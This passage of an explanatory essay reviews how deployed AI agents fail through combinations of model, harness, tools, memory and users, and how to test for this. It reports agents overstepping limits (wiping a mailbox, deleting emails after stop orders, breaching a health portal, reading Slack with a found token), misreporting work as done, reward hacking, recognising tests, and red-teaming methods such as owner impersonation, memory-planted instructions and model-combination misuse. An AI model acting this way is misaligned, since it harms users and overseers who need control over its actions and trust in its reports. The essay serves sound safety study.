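If toxicity only drifted at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is a much weaker sign of a loop than the 85% for Llama. With LCO, toxicity rose in close to half of the runs or fewer for all four models. But LCO selects tweets partly by a toxicity score, so some of that improvement follows directly from how it selects them. The engagement scores came from GPT-3.5, and real readers might reward different things.

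These models are old by 2026 standards, but newer ones have similar problems. *COBALT* (2026) describes coding tasks in which some of the tests are wrong and the model can change only its own program. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to satisfy the faulty feedback, and training on examples with such errors reduced the problem without removing it. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, instead uses faulty tests to see whether models will tamper with the tests themselves.

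*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turns a set of simple grid puzzles into text. Without any training on the puzzles, frontier models also pursued the visible reward at the expense of hidden safety goals. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task, so a good safety score on such a test may not last once the model understands what earns the reward.

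## When the assistant can act and takes orders from several people

Most of the harms described so far began as text that somebody could still read and reject, but an agent can act before anyone has that chance. Suppose the hiker from the earlier examples lets her assistant manage her bookings and join a group chat about a weekend trip. She writes "cancel Saturday", meaning the guided walk, and the agent cancels the train tickets. In an ordinary chat window, she could have corrected the same misreading with one more message.

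An assistant that keeps memories between conversations can carry a mistake from one into another. If a user jokes that she eats any mushroom she finds, the assistant may save the remark as a preference. When she asks about an orange mushroom months later, the assistant sees the saved preference but nothing to show that she was joking.

The chain of command described earlier ranks the user above retrieved text, which helps only if the agent can tell who the user is. In the group chat, messages from the hiker, her friend Anna and a stranger Anna invited may all reach the agent in much the same form. When the stranger asks for the door code of their cabin, the agent has to work out whether he may have it.

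### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had tools and memory and talked with several people. They used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, files, scheduled tasks and a command line. Each of the six agents ran on its own virtual machine and had an owner, who set it up and kept authority over it. Everyone else who talked to it was a non-owner. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could rewrite the text files that held their instructions and notes.

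In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in the agents, mostly through ordinary conversation by email and on the chat service Discord. The study describes eleven cases. It gives no failure rates because the aim was to show that serious failures can happen, and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. For example, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. OpenClaw was also an early product with many bugs, and the agents had very broad permissions.

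### Obeying people who are not the owner

One researcher, who was not their owner, asked the agents Doug and Mira to run commands, list files and transfer data. They carried out most of the requests, although none benefited their owner. Another researcher told the agent Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails. A third agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent all of it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

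The case fits the definition of an interaction failure because the harm came from the combination of an ordinary request, the wrong person making it and an agent with access to private mail. The request would not appear on a list of harmful prompts. Sending the same list would have been helpful if the owner had asked Ash for it, and a stranger could have done little with it if the mailbox had held nothing private.

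Nobody repeated these conversations with a different model in the same position, so it is uncertain how much the model contributed to the failures. Agents on both Kimi and Claude obeyed non-owners, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one company's training. Agents running on the same model can also respond differently to the same request. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, which shared a model, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

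Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom they serve, who else they deal with and who might be affected. The instructions named an owner, but the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. In one case, a researcher pressed Ash to make amends for naming people in a public post and rejected each remedy as too small. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server, but one message from its owner reversed that decision.

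A researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's display name. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where the earlier conversation was missing from its context, Ash accepted the name and obeyed orders to delete its own memory files. The model and the impostor were the same both times, so the difference probably came from the context.

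### Wiping a mailbox to keep a secret

A non-owner emailed Ash a secret, a made-up password. Ash agreed to keep it but then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. She asked Ash to delete the email, but it couldn't delete single messages because its owner hadn't finished setting it up. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting its whole email client, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked, and it carried out the reset. Its owner had to reinstall the email software by hand.

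Asking for confirmation before a destructive step is a standard safeguard. Ash did ask, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion rather than the owner, who might well have refused. A less insistent user might have accepted Ash's earlier, partial suggestions. Ash also lacked a working delete function, which would have let it remove one message and keep the rest. Checking the setup would have revealed that the function was missing, but hardly anyone would have predicted from this that Ash would disable its own email.

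The model was also at fault. Ash could have told the non-owner to change her password, as Shapira and colleagues point out, and it had all the information it needed in its context to do so. A better model might have avoided the damage with the same tools and user. The case still counts as an interaction failure, but we can't tell from a single conversation how often other runs would end the same way.

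### Reports of work that was not done

After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine, and the owner could still read the email in the mailbox on the provider's server. If Ash's machine had held the only copy, both the reset and the report would have been correct. The reset had also removed Ash's normal means of checking whether the email was gone.

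When a researcher demanded that Ash forget some names, the agent removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the names were still in the current conversation, which the model was reading on every turn, and another researcher soon noticed the contradiction. Ash accurately explained the difference between its saved files and the conversation, but the explanation sounded like an excuse. A user who asks an agent to forget something needs to know whether it has changed the saved notes, the current context or both.

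In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running. The model would have passed a question-and-answer test on this risk, because it failed only to apply what it knew to its own work.

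Ash's promises to stop talking are closer to a failure of the model. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. The software had no mute function, so Ash could not enforce the promise, but the model could have avoided making it. Testers could test any agent that lacks a mute function for such empty promises, whoever its users are.

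### How a saved note spreads a mistake

An outsider can also gain lasting influence through an agent's memory. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. He could edit the document whenever he liked, so instructions he added later reached Ash in new sessions. The text was planted, as in indirect prompt injection, but Ash returned to it through the link in its own memory. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

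A reviewer who read Ash's memory file on the day of the first conversation would have found a link to a harmless set of rules for a chat server. Later edits to those rules made them dangerous without changing the memory file. Reviewing an agent's notes when it saves them is therefore not enough if the notes point to something that other people control.

Shared notes can help too. After Doug refused the request to move a file, it read Mira's summary of the day and warned that the researcher was repeating a pattern of requests. The two agents then agreed on a more cautious rule. Shared notes could have spread a false accusation just as easily. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner made up a story about a dangerous man, and Ash emailed the story to its contacts.

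### Attempts that failed, and what engineering could fix

The agents resisted many attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge. Another would not spread a message containing hidden instructions, whether encoded or inside an image. Jarvis, which had already given away private emails, refused to alter stored messages directly, although it had the technical access. These requests looked like attacks, but many of the agents' failures began with something that looked like office work.

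In one of the successes, the agents Doug and Mira rejected a false warning, but their check was unreliable. A researcher had emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had taken over his Discord account. They checked by asking the Discord account, but a thief would also have replied that nothing was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably remove, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The missing delete function is contingent. They consider prompt injection fundamental because the model cannot reliably verify who wrote the text in its context. Some problems are both. Engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still lose track of which channels other people can see.

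Software outside the model could prevent some of the harm, for example by checking the permanent ID of the account that sent a request before running a destructive command. Shapira and colleagues accept that a recorded ID would help on Discord but expect difficulties when an agent works across many services. Such a check would also do less to prevent cases like the leaked emails. An owner may want the agent to answer strangers, and a list of account IDs can't determine how much of an email the agent should share with them.

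*Agents of Chaos* leaves open how common authority failures are. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated tasks, each with a rule the agent could break. In one task, an agent reviews a building permit. It has a summary that lists every inspection as passed, but the underlying records show that a fire-safety check is still pending. GPT-5.4 plays a user who pushes the agent to approve the permit anyway. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs, and several exceeded 70%. Because the tasks include a trap and a pushy user, these rates will be much higher than in everyday work.

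Jia and colleagues ran each task twice, changing only a short passage about authority. In one run they told the agent that it was trusted to work independently, and in the other they warned it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most risk categories. A deployer can therefore make the same model more or less safe with a sentence or two of instructions.

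### An instruction lost in a summary

That protection works only while the sentence stays in the context. Compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary, may keep the task but lose a rule about how to do it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that this arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

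Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Yue was unsure of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

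*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested her explanation with a simulated inbox. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, received the same kind of instruction and worked until its history exceeded 100,000 tokens. The software then compacted the history into a summary, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue without giving permission to delete anything. The instruction survived in 25 of 100 summaries.

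| Condition | Sessions in which the agent deleted emails without permission |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction, rule kept in the summary | 2 of 25 |
| After compaction, rule lost | 28 of 75 |
| After compaction, user restates the rule | 13 of 100 |

Deletions occurred in 37% of the sessions that had lost the rule and 8% of those that had kept it. The last row is stronger evidence that the missing rule was a cause, because those sessions began from the same summaries and mailboxes as the other sessions after compaction. Restating the rule cut the overall rate from 30% to 13%, though the assistant sometimes broke the rule even with it in view. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern across seven models, with violations in 38% of cases when the summary dropped the rule and none when the summary kept it.

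If Yue's account is right, her case is the clearest example here of an interaction failure in a deployed system. The instruction was sensible, the emails were ordinary, and the same arrangement had worked in a smaller inbox. Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have delivered them too late, or the model may have given them too little weight.

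Summaries seem more likely to keep what an agent needs to continue its work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 constraints that users had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

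Models differ widely in how many rules their summaries omit. On programming tasks with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the summary prompt asked them to keep constraints. Some agents cheated on these tasks, but Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first compaction, so a missing rule and a violation in the same session do not prove that one caused the other.

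The loss of users' standing rules in summaries looks fixable. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out the rules and attach them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. On questions with two possible answers, replies then followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. Chen reduced violations to zero by keeping the rules outside the summary, but reports that this method fails in some situations.

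When an agent has gone wrong, the user needs a way to stop it that does not rely on the model reading a message. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends live monitoring and mechanisms that can interrupt an agent. For Yue, cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would have been one such mechanism.

### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents fit the definition less well. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach.

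The agent might have behaved the same way on a different website, even though the breach looks like an interaction failure because the request for health research and the public statistics site were both harmless. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents force their way past access controls on unrelated sites, the tendency probably comes from the model or its standing instructions. A tester could look for it by giving the model tools and any locked system, without recreating this portal or request.

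The Medicare breach therefore looks more like a failure of the model, which the agent's tools turned into an intrusion. The portal may also have had a fault, since an outsider got in. To rule out an interaction, OpenAI would have to repeat the task in a safe copy of the portal, with different models and different instructions about access, and publish the results. The company has begun to release incident reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six under the company's new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that four more followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

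The other incident began earlier in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a community-edited German wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. Fortune (2026) points out that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had broken the story.

A message board needs an editable page and more than one agent. Each agent's post became retrieved text for the others, so the feedback loop described in the previous section could run between agents without a person. Testing one agent alone might have revealed a strange edit to a website, but not a conversation, so the wiki incident is a better candidate for an interaction failure than the Medicare breach. This judgement could change if the agents were instructed to coordinate by any available means, because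 a careful reader could then have predicted trouble from the instructions alone.

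## Why tests of the model alone miss these failures, and what can catch them

Most safety tests examine a model by itself, so they can miss failures that depend on other agents, as in the wiki incident, or on users and web pages. The argument that such tests cannot certify an assistant runs as follows:

1. Whether an assistant does harm can depend on the combination of model, instructions, tools, memory, user and retrieved text.
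2. There are too many combinations for anyone to test them all.
3. A model-level test covers only the few combinations in which most of these elements are absent.
4. A model that passes may therefore still do harm as part of an assistant.

Tests of the model alone are useful even though they miss these failures, and a given assistant may be safe. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, tests a model together with its environment and its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions.

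### How fast the combinations grow

Suppose the maker of the hiking app lists what can vary in its assistant: 3 system prompts, 4 tools that can each be on or off (16 settings), 50 sets of notes in memory, 200 questions and 1,000 web pages. If the assistant reads one page per answer, the number of combinations is

3 × 16 × 50 × 200 × 1,000 = 480,000,000

Running every test at one per second would take about 15 years. If the assistant reads two pages per answer, there are 499,500 possible pairs of pages, and the tests would take about 7,600 years. Testing the model alone on the same 200 questions covers 200 cases, none of which includes a web page.

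Software engineers partly solve this problem with combinatorial interaction testing, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a precedent for their work on agents. Testers choose a set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. Each test covers many pairs, so the set can be far smaller than the full list of combinations. The hiking app would still need at least 200,000 tests, because testers must pair every question with every page. But if its maker sorted the questions into 20 kinds and the pages and memory notes into 10 kinds each, the minimum would fall to 200.

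The large count therefore doesn't justify testing without any pages. But the shortcut works only if the tester sorts the pages by the differences that matter. Sorting them by subject would have grouped the satire about eating rocks with serious geology. Covering every pair also misses failures that need three elements, such as the 18 that Zhang and colleagues found among updates whose pairs were all safe.

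### What a model's own score still tells a deployer

A test score for the model alone would be good evidence if it predicted how the assistant behaves. Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) tested this with six leading models and four sets of questions, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The first alternated between reasoning and acting, the second used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls and merged the replies. Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

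The reasoning harness and the multi-agent harness each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of harness only 0.5%. These averages support the view that a model's direct score carries over to many assistants.

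However, averages over the six models hide large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer uses a particular model in a particular harness, so the average is a poor guide to how its own product will behave.

Part of the map-reduce effect may come from the measurement. Splitting a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options, so the model answered an open question. Gringras found that this change of format alone could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points. Model-level scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. The questions measure only what a system writes. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so an independent repeat would help.

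Harnesses make a larger difference when agents can act. For *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which a user asks for something harmless and the agent encounters a malicious instruction in a file, message or setting. They ran each task three times in simulated workplaces. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, for the four models they tested in all three harnesses.

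| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every harness, though only narrowly in Hermes. A deployer with results from only one harness could reasonably have ruled Kimi out for the others. But results from one harness would not have settled the choice between MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2, because MiniMax was safer in OpenClaw and Hermes and GLM was safer in Nanobot.

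GLM-5.2 also shows why testing whether a model recognises danger is not enough. In OpenClaw, it identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%. These figures add up to 146.9%, so in at least 46.9% of runs GLM-5.2 must have both identified a risk and done what the attacker wanted.

Safety may still depend on the harness as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. One possible reason is that weaker models fail the same tasks in every harness.

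*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed published measures for evaluating AI systems and found that most apply to a single component, usually the model or its outputs. It found no case where anyone had traced such a measurement to a harm that users experienced.

### One model inside five scientific agents

The study of chemistry agents by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, directly tests whether building on a model changes its safety. It kept the model, the 50 requests and the judges the same and changed only the agent software around the model. With the requests as written, no agent made GPT-6-Luna more harmful.

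Lee and colleagues also disguised each request in three ways: presenting it through a scientific role, rewriting it in the past tense, and using an automated attacker that rewords it in response to each reply. With the automated attacker, the agents built on GPT-6-Luna were no longer as safe as the model alone. The last two columns of the table show the results for whichever approach worked best against each system, counting the direct request as a fourth approach.

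| Model | Automated attacker: model alone | Automated attacker: five agents | Best approach: model alone | Best approach: five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% | 26% | 52–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% | 36% | 36–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% | 16% | 18–30% |

The automated attacker's results exaggerate the change in the three newer models. The attacker succeeded on only 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, but putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 26%, so the attacker had missed weaknesses that were easy to find. With the most successful approach for each system, the rate for GPT-6-Luna still rises in all five agents, from 16% for the model alone to between 18% and 30%. However, each request counts for two percentage points, and the automated attacker ran only once per system.

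A test of scientific ability would not have identified the unsafe agents. GPT-5.2 alone correctly answered 62% of a set of difficult science questions. ChemToolAgent raised this to 68% and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, yet both made harmful answers to direct requests much more common. STELLA raised accuracy to 76% and left harmful answers at 2%.

### Combining systems that each behave safely

Harm can also arise when someone combines models from separate products. A person who wants help with a harmful task can give the difficult but innocent part to a strong model and the easy, harmful part to a weaker model that seldom refuses. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that this worked for several tasks, including writing code with deliberate security flaws. One pair of models succeeded in 43% of attempts at that task, while each model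 alone succeeded in about 3% or less.

The strong model did nothing that its developer would have wanted it to refuse, so better refusal training would not have prevented the harm. The weak model usually failed because it lacked skill, not because it refused, so calling it "safe" overstates its safety. These models are long out of date, but splitting a task between a strong model and a weak one does not depend on them, and Jones and colleagues found that it worked better as either model improved.

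Later work has extended the point beyond pairs of models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that tests of single models may understate risk and calls for tests of how models interact. Spera's proof concerns agents that reach a forbidden goal only by combining capabilities. Spera adds that a chart showing which single capabilities lead to which others cannot reveal this danger.

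*AgentRFC* (2026) applies the idea to the protocols that connect agents with tools. If an assistant trusts one server, and that server passes some requests to another, text planted on the second server can reach the assistant through the first. Checking either connection alone would not reveal this route. The findings are preliminary.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest way to look for interaction failures is to change one element at a time, as described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After a small change to the instructions, which ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2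 of 500 (0.4%).

As the invented health assistant showed, varying factors singly can miss harm that needs two of them at once.

Changing only one thing in an agent can also be hard. Lee and colleagues switched off STELLA's external tools, but had to leave its code interpreter on because STELLA uses it to produce the final answer. With GPT-5.5, the automated attacker's success rate fell only from 54% to 52%. Switching off memory instead raised it to 56%. Neither result shows which part of the harness weakened the model's refusals.

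The scoring has to be reliable too. Gringras found that a simple scorer that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Working backwards from the harm

Hazard analysis avoids the need to list combinations by starting from the harm. One version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which no part had failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the full method. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise its steps, which an analyst could apply to the hiker's assistant as follows:

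1. Name a loss, meaning harm to something that people value. Here, the hiker's private information reaches someone she did not choose.
2. Name a hazard, a state of the system that leads to the loss in the worst conditions. Here, an outgoing message contains text from her private mail and is addressed to a person she did not name.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what comes back. The hiker gives requests to the assistant. The model issues commands to fetch pages and send mail, and receives page text and delivery notices. The drawing reveals a gap, because the hiker sees the assistant's summary but not the message it sent.
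4. Find unsafe control actions by asking how each command could cause a hazard. A command can be missing, wrong in the circumstances, badly timed, or of the wrong duration.
5. Describe how each unsafe action could come about. A web page might contain a planted command. Without any attacker, the hiker might ask the assistant to forward "the plan" to the walk's organiser, and the assistant might take an old address from the club's page and attach a whole email thread.
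6. Turn each unsafe action into a constraint. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the pattern "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E".

For the command to send mail, steps 4 and 6 might produce the table below. Its examples go beyond privacy, because a full analysis would also list losses such as an injury on the walk.

| Problem with the command | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
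| Missing | The assistant never sends the cancellation that the hiker asked for | It must send the message or report that it has not |
| Wrong in the circumstances | It sends private mail to an address from a web page | It must not do so unless she has seen the message and address and approved them |
| Badly timed | It sends the route before checking whether the path is open | It must check the path first |
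| Wrong duration | It tells three of six walkers about a new meeting place, then stops | It must continue or list the people it has not told |

Step 5 often shows that a controller has wrong information about the situation. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a spacecraft computer that disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air because it has the wrong position. In the hiker's case, the model has the wrong address for the organiser, although the mail tool works correctly.

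In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar case, in which an assistant resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting and agrees to move the meeting. The assistant then mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

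To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the model inspect every command before it runs. Labels would mark each piece of data as private or public. The software would block some uses, require others, allow others without asking, and ask the user about the rest. The researchers checked a logical model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples up to a set size. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The researchers had not yet built the software, and its protection would depend on correct labels. If a calendar tool mislabeled the treatment as public, the software would let it through.

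STPA is tedious, but people can finish it because the amount of work depends on the number of commands, not the number of web pages. Raeisdanaei and colleagues estimate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe actions and 320 ways for those actions to occur. At the same ratio, the hiker's two commands would give 8 unsafe actions and 32 ways for them to occur.

Language models can draft parts of the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked through a checklist of unsafe actions effectively. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates a blank entry for every command and every type of problem, which the model must fill in or mark as not applicable. People still need to review the result, since two earlier evaluations cited by Raeisdanaei and colleagues found that at most about half of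 model-written entries were correct.

Analysts using STPA may still miss some losses, and some constraints are impossible to check. For example, the app cannot check the constraint "The assistant must not call a poisonous mushroom edible" because it cannot tell which mushroom the hiker is holding.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. At the time, none of the leading AI companies described a structured hazard analysis in detail.

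### Simulated environments

A simulation lets testers run an agent through thousands of situations without hurting anyone, but somebody has to invent the situations. In the study by Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 expanded examples by human experts into 1,072 scenarios, built the simulated tools, played the pushy user and served as the main judge. Other models and people checked samples of its work. These checks can remove a bad scenario or correct a verdict, but they do not add kinds of mistakes that were missing from both the experts' examples and GPT-5.4's scenarios.

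Building tests from real tasks reduces this problem. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one of the flagged cases, an employee asked Astra for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. A list of harmful prompts would be unlikely to include a request to fix notifications.

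The simulation covers only one turn per task, so it cannot show a mistake that grows over a long exchange. Its users are employees of an AI company, and OpenAI describes the results as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety outside the company. Astra's written reasoning also showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

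### Real users, staged release and incident reports

Simulated patients did not predict how people would fare in the medical trial described earlier, so some failures will come to light only with real users. The difficulty with trials is that serious harm may be rare. If testers see no harmful outcome in n independent conversations, the highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

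3 ÷ n

The medical trial had about 1,800 conversations with models. Even if none of them had ended in harm, the true rate of harm could still have been 1 in 600. In a product with a million similar conversations a day, that rate would mean almost 1,700 harmful conversations daily. Some trials, such as the experiment on delusions mentioned earlier, would also be unethical to run.

A company can collect far more conversations by releasing a product in stages and watching what happens. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first, then extend it to more defenders. Releasing in stages limits the damage from an early failure. But security testers will not reveal how the assistant treats a lonely or sick person, so the early group has to resemble the later users in relevant ways.

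After the release, OpenAI continues to monitor Astra for misaligned behaviour, covering all tool use by outside customers. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but Astra's reasoning contains fewer signs of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Harm away from the computer is even harder to detect. If a user follows bad medical advice and never returns, the company's records contain only an ordinary conversation.

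Incident reports can reveal combinations that nobody thought to test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with very difficult hacking exercises and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Another new test gave agents a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

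Such tests protect well against a repeat of the same incident but are weaker evidence about different ones. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted targets does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, and they seldom include the number of similar uses that went well, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

### What the 2026 system cards test

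Developers' system cards now include many tests of more than the bare model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model, released with different safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its tests of planted commands, described earlier, compare results with and without safeguards. OpenAI's card for Astra includes tests by outside organisations and mental health conversations in which simulated users respond to the model's replies.

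OpenAI also tested its models in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with vague instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to ask the user before acting). The table shows the share of runs with unintended harmful outcomes.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful outcomes, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
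| All harmful outcomes, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 10.8 percentage points and Astra's by only 0.4. Testing Sol without the policy would have made the product look much worse than it was. The results also support the view that a better model can depend less on its instructions, although the policy still prevented more than a third of Astra's unauthorised transactions.

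Many of the card's other tests deliberately leave out the product's safeguards. OpenAI says it wants the model's own behaviour to be acceptable without them. Such behaviour is a sensible second line of defence, but the tests then score a system that ordinary users never use.

Even the broader tests have gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures of communication between agents do not cover agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness, although it had noticed such communication in internal testing. The mental health simulations score whether each reply follows OpenAI's policies, but they do not measure whether a real person's beliefs become more or less accurate. HealthBench, the card's main health test, scores the answers and does not track what patients do after reading them.

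A developer's card also cannot cover every product that other companies build on the model. The maker of the hiking app adds its own instructions, tools and sources, so it would have to run its own tests of the resulting assistant. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the bare model alongside the assistant to tell whether a weakness came from the model or the harness. They also advise repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or coordinating software changes.

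## Who is responsible when no single part failed

Testing can show which changes would prevent a failure, but not who should make them or who should pay if nobody does. After an interaction failure, each person or company involved can blame the others, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls "mutual deflection".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the hiker asks her app's assistant, "How many times do I have to boil a jack-o'-lantern mushroom to make it safe?" Boiling does not make this poisonous orange mushroom safe, but the question assumes that it does. The assistant finds an April Fools' page on a mushroom club's website that recommends boiling the mushroom three times and stirring with a lucky sock. The assistant leaves out the sock and answers "three times". The hiker serves the mushroom to her friend Anna, who spends two days in hospital.

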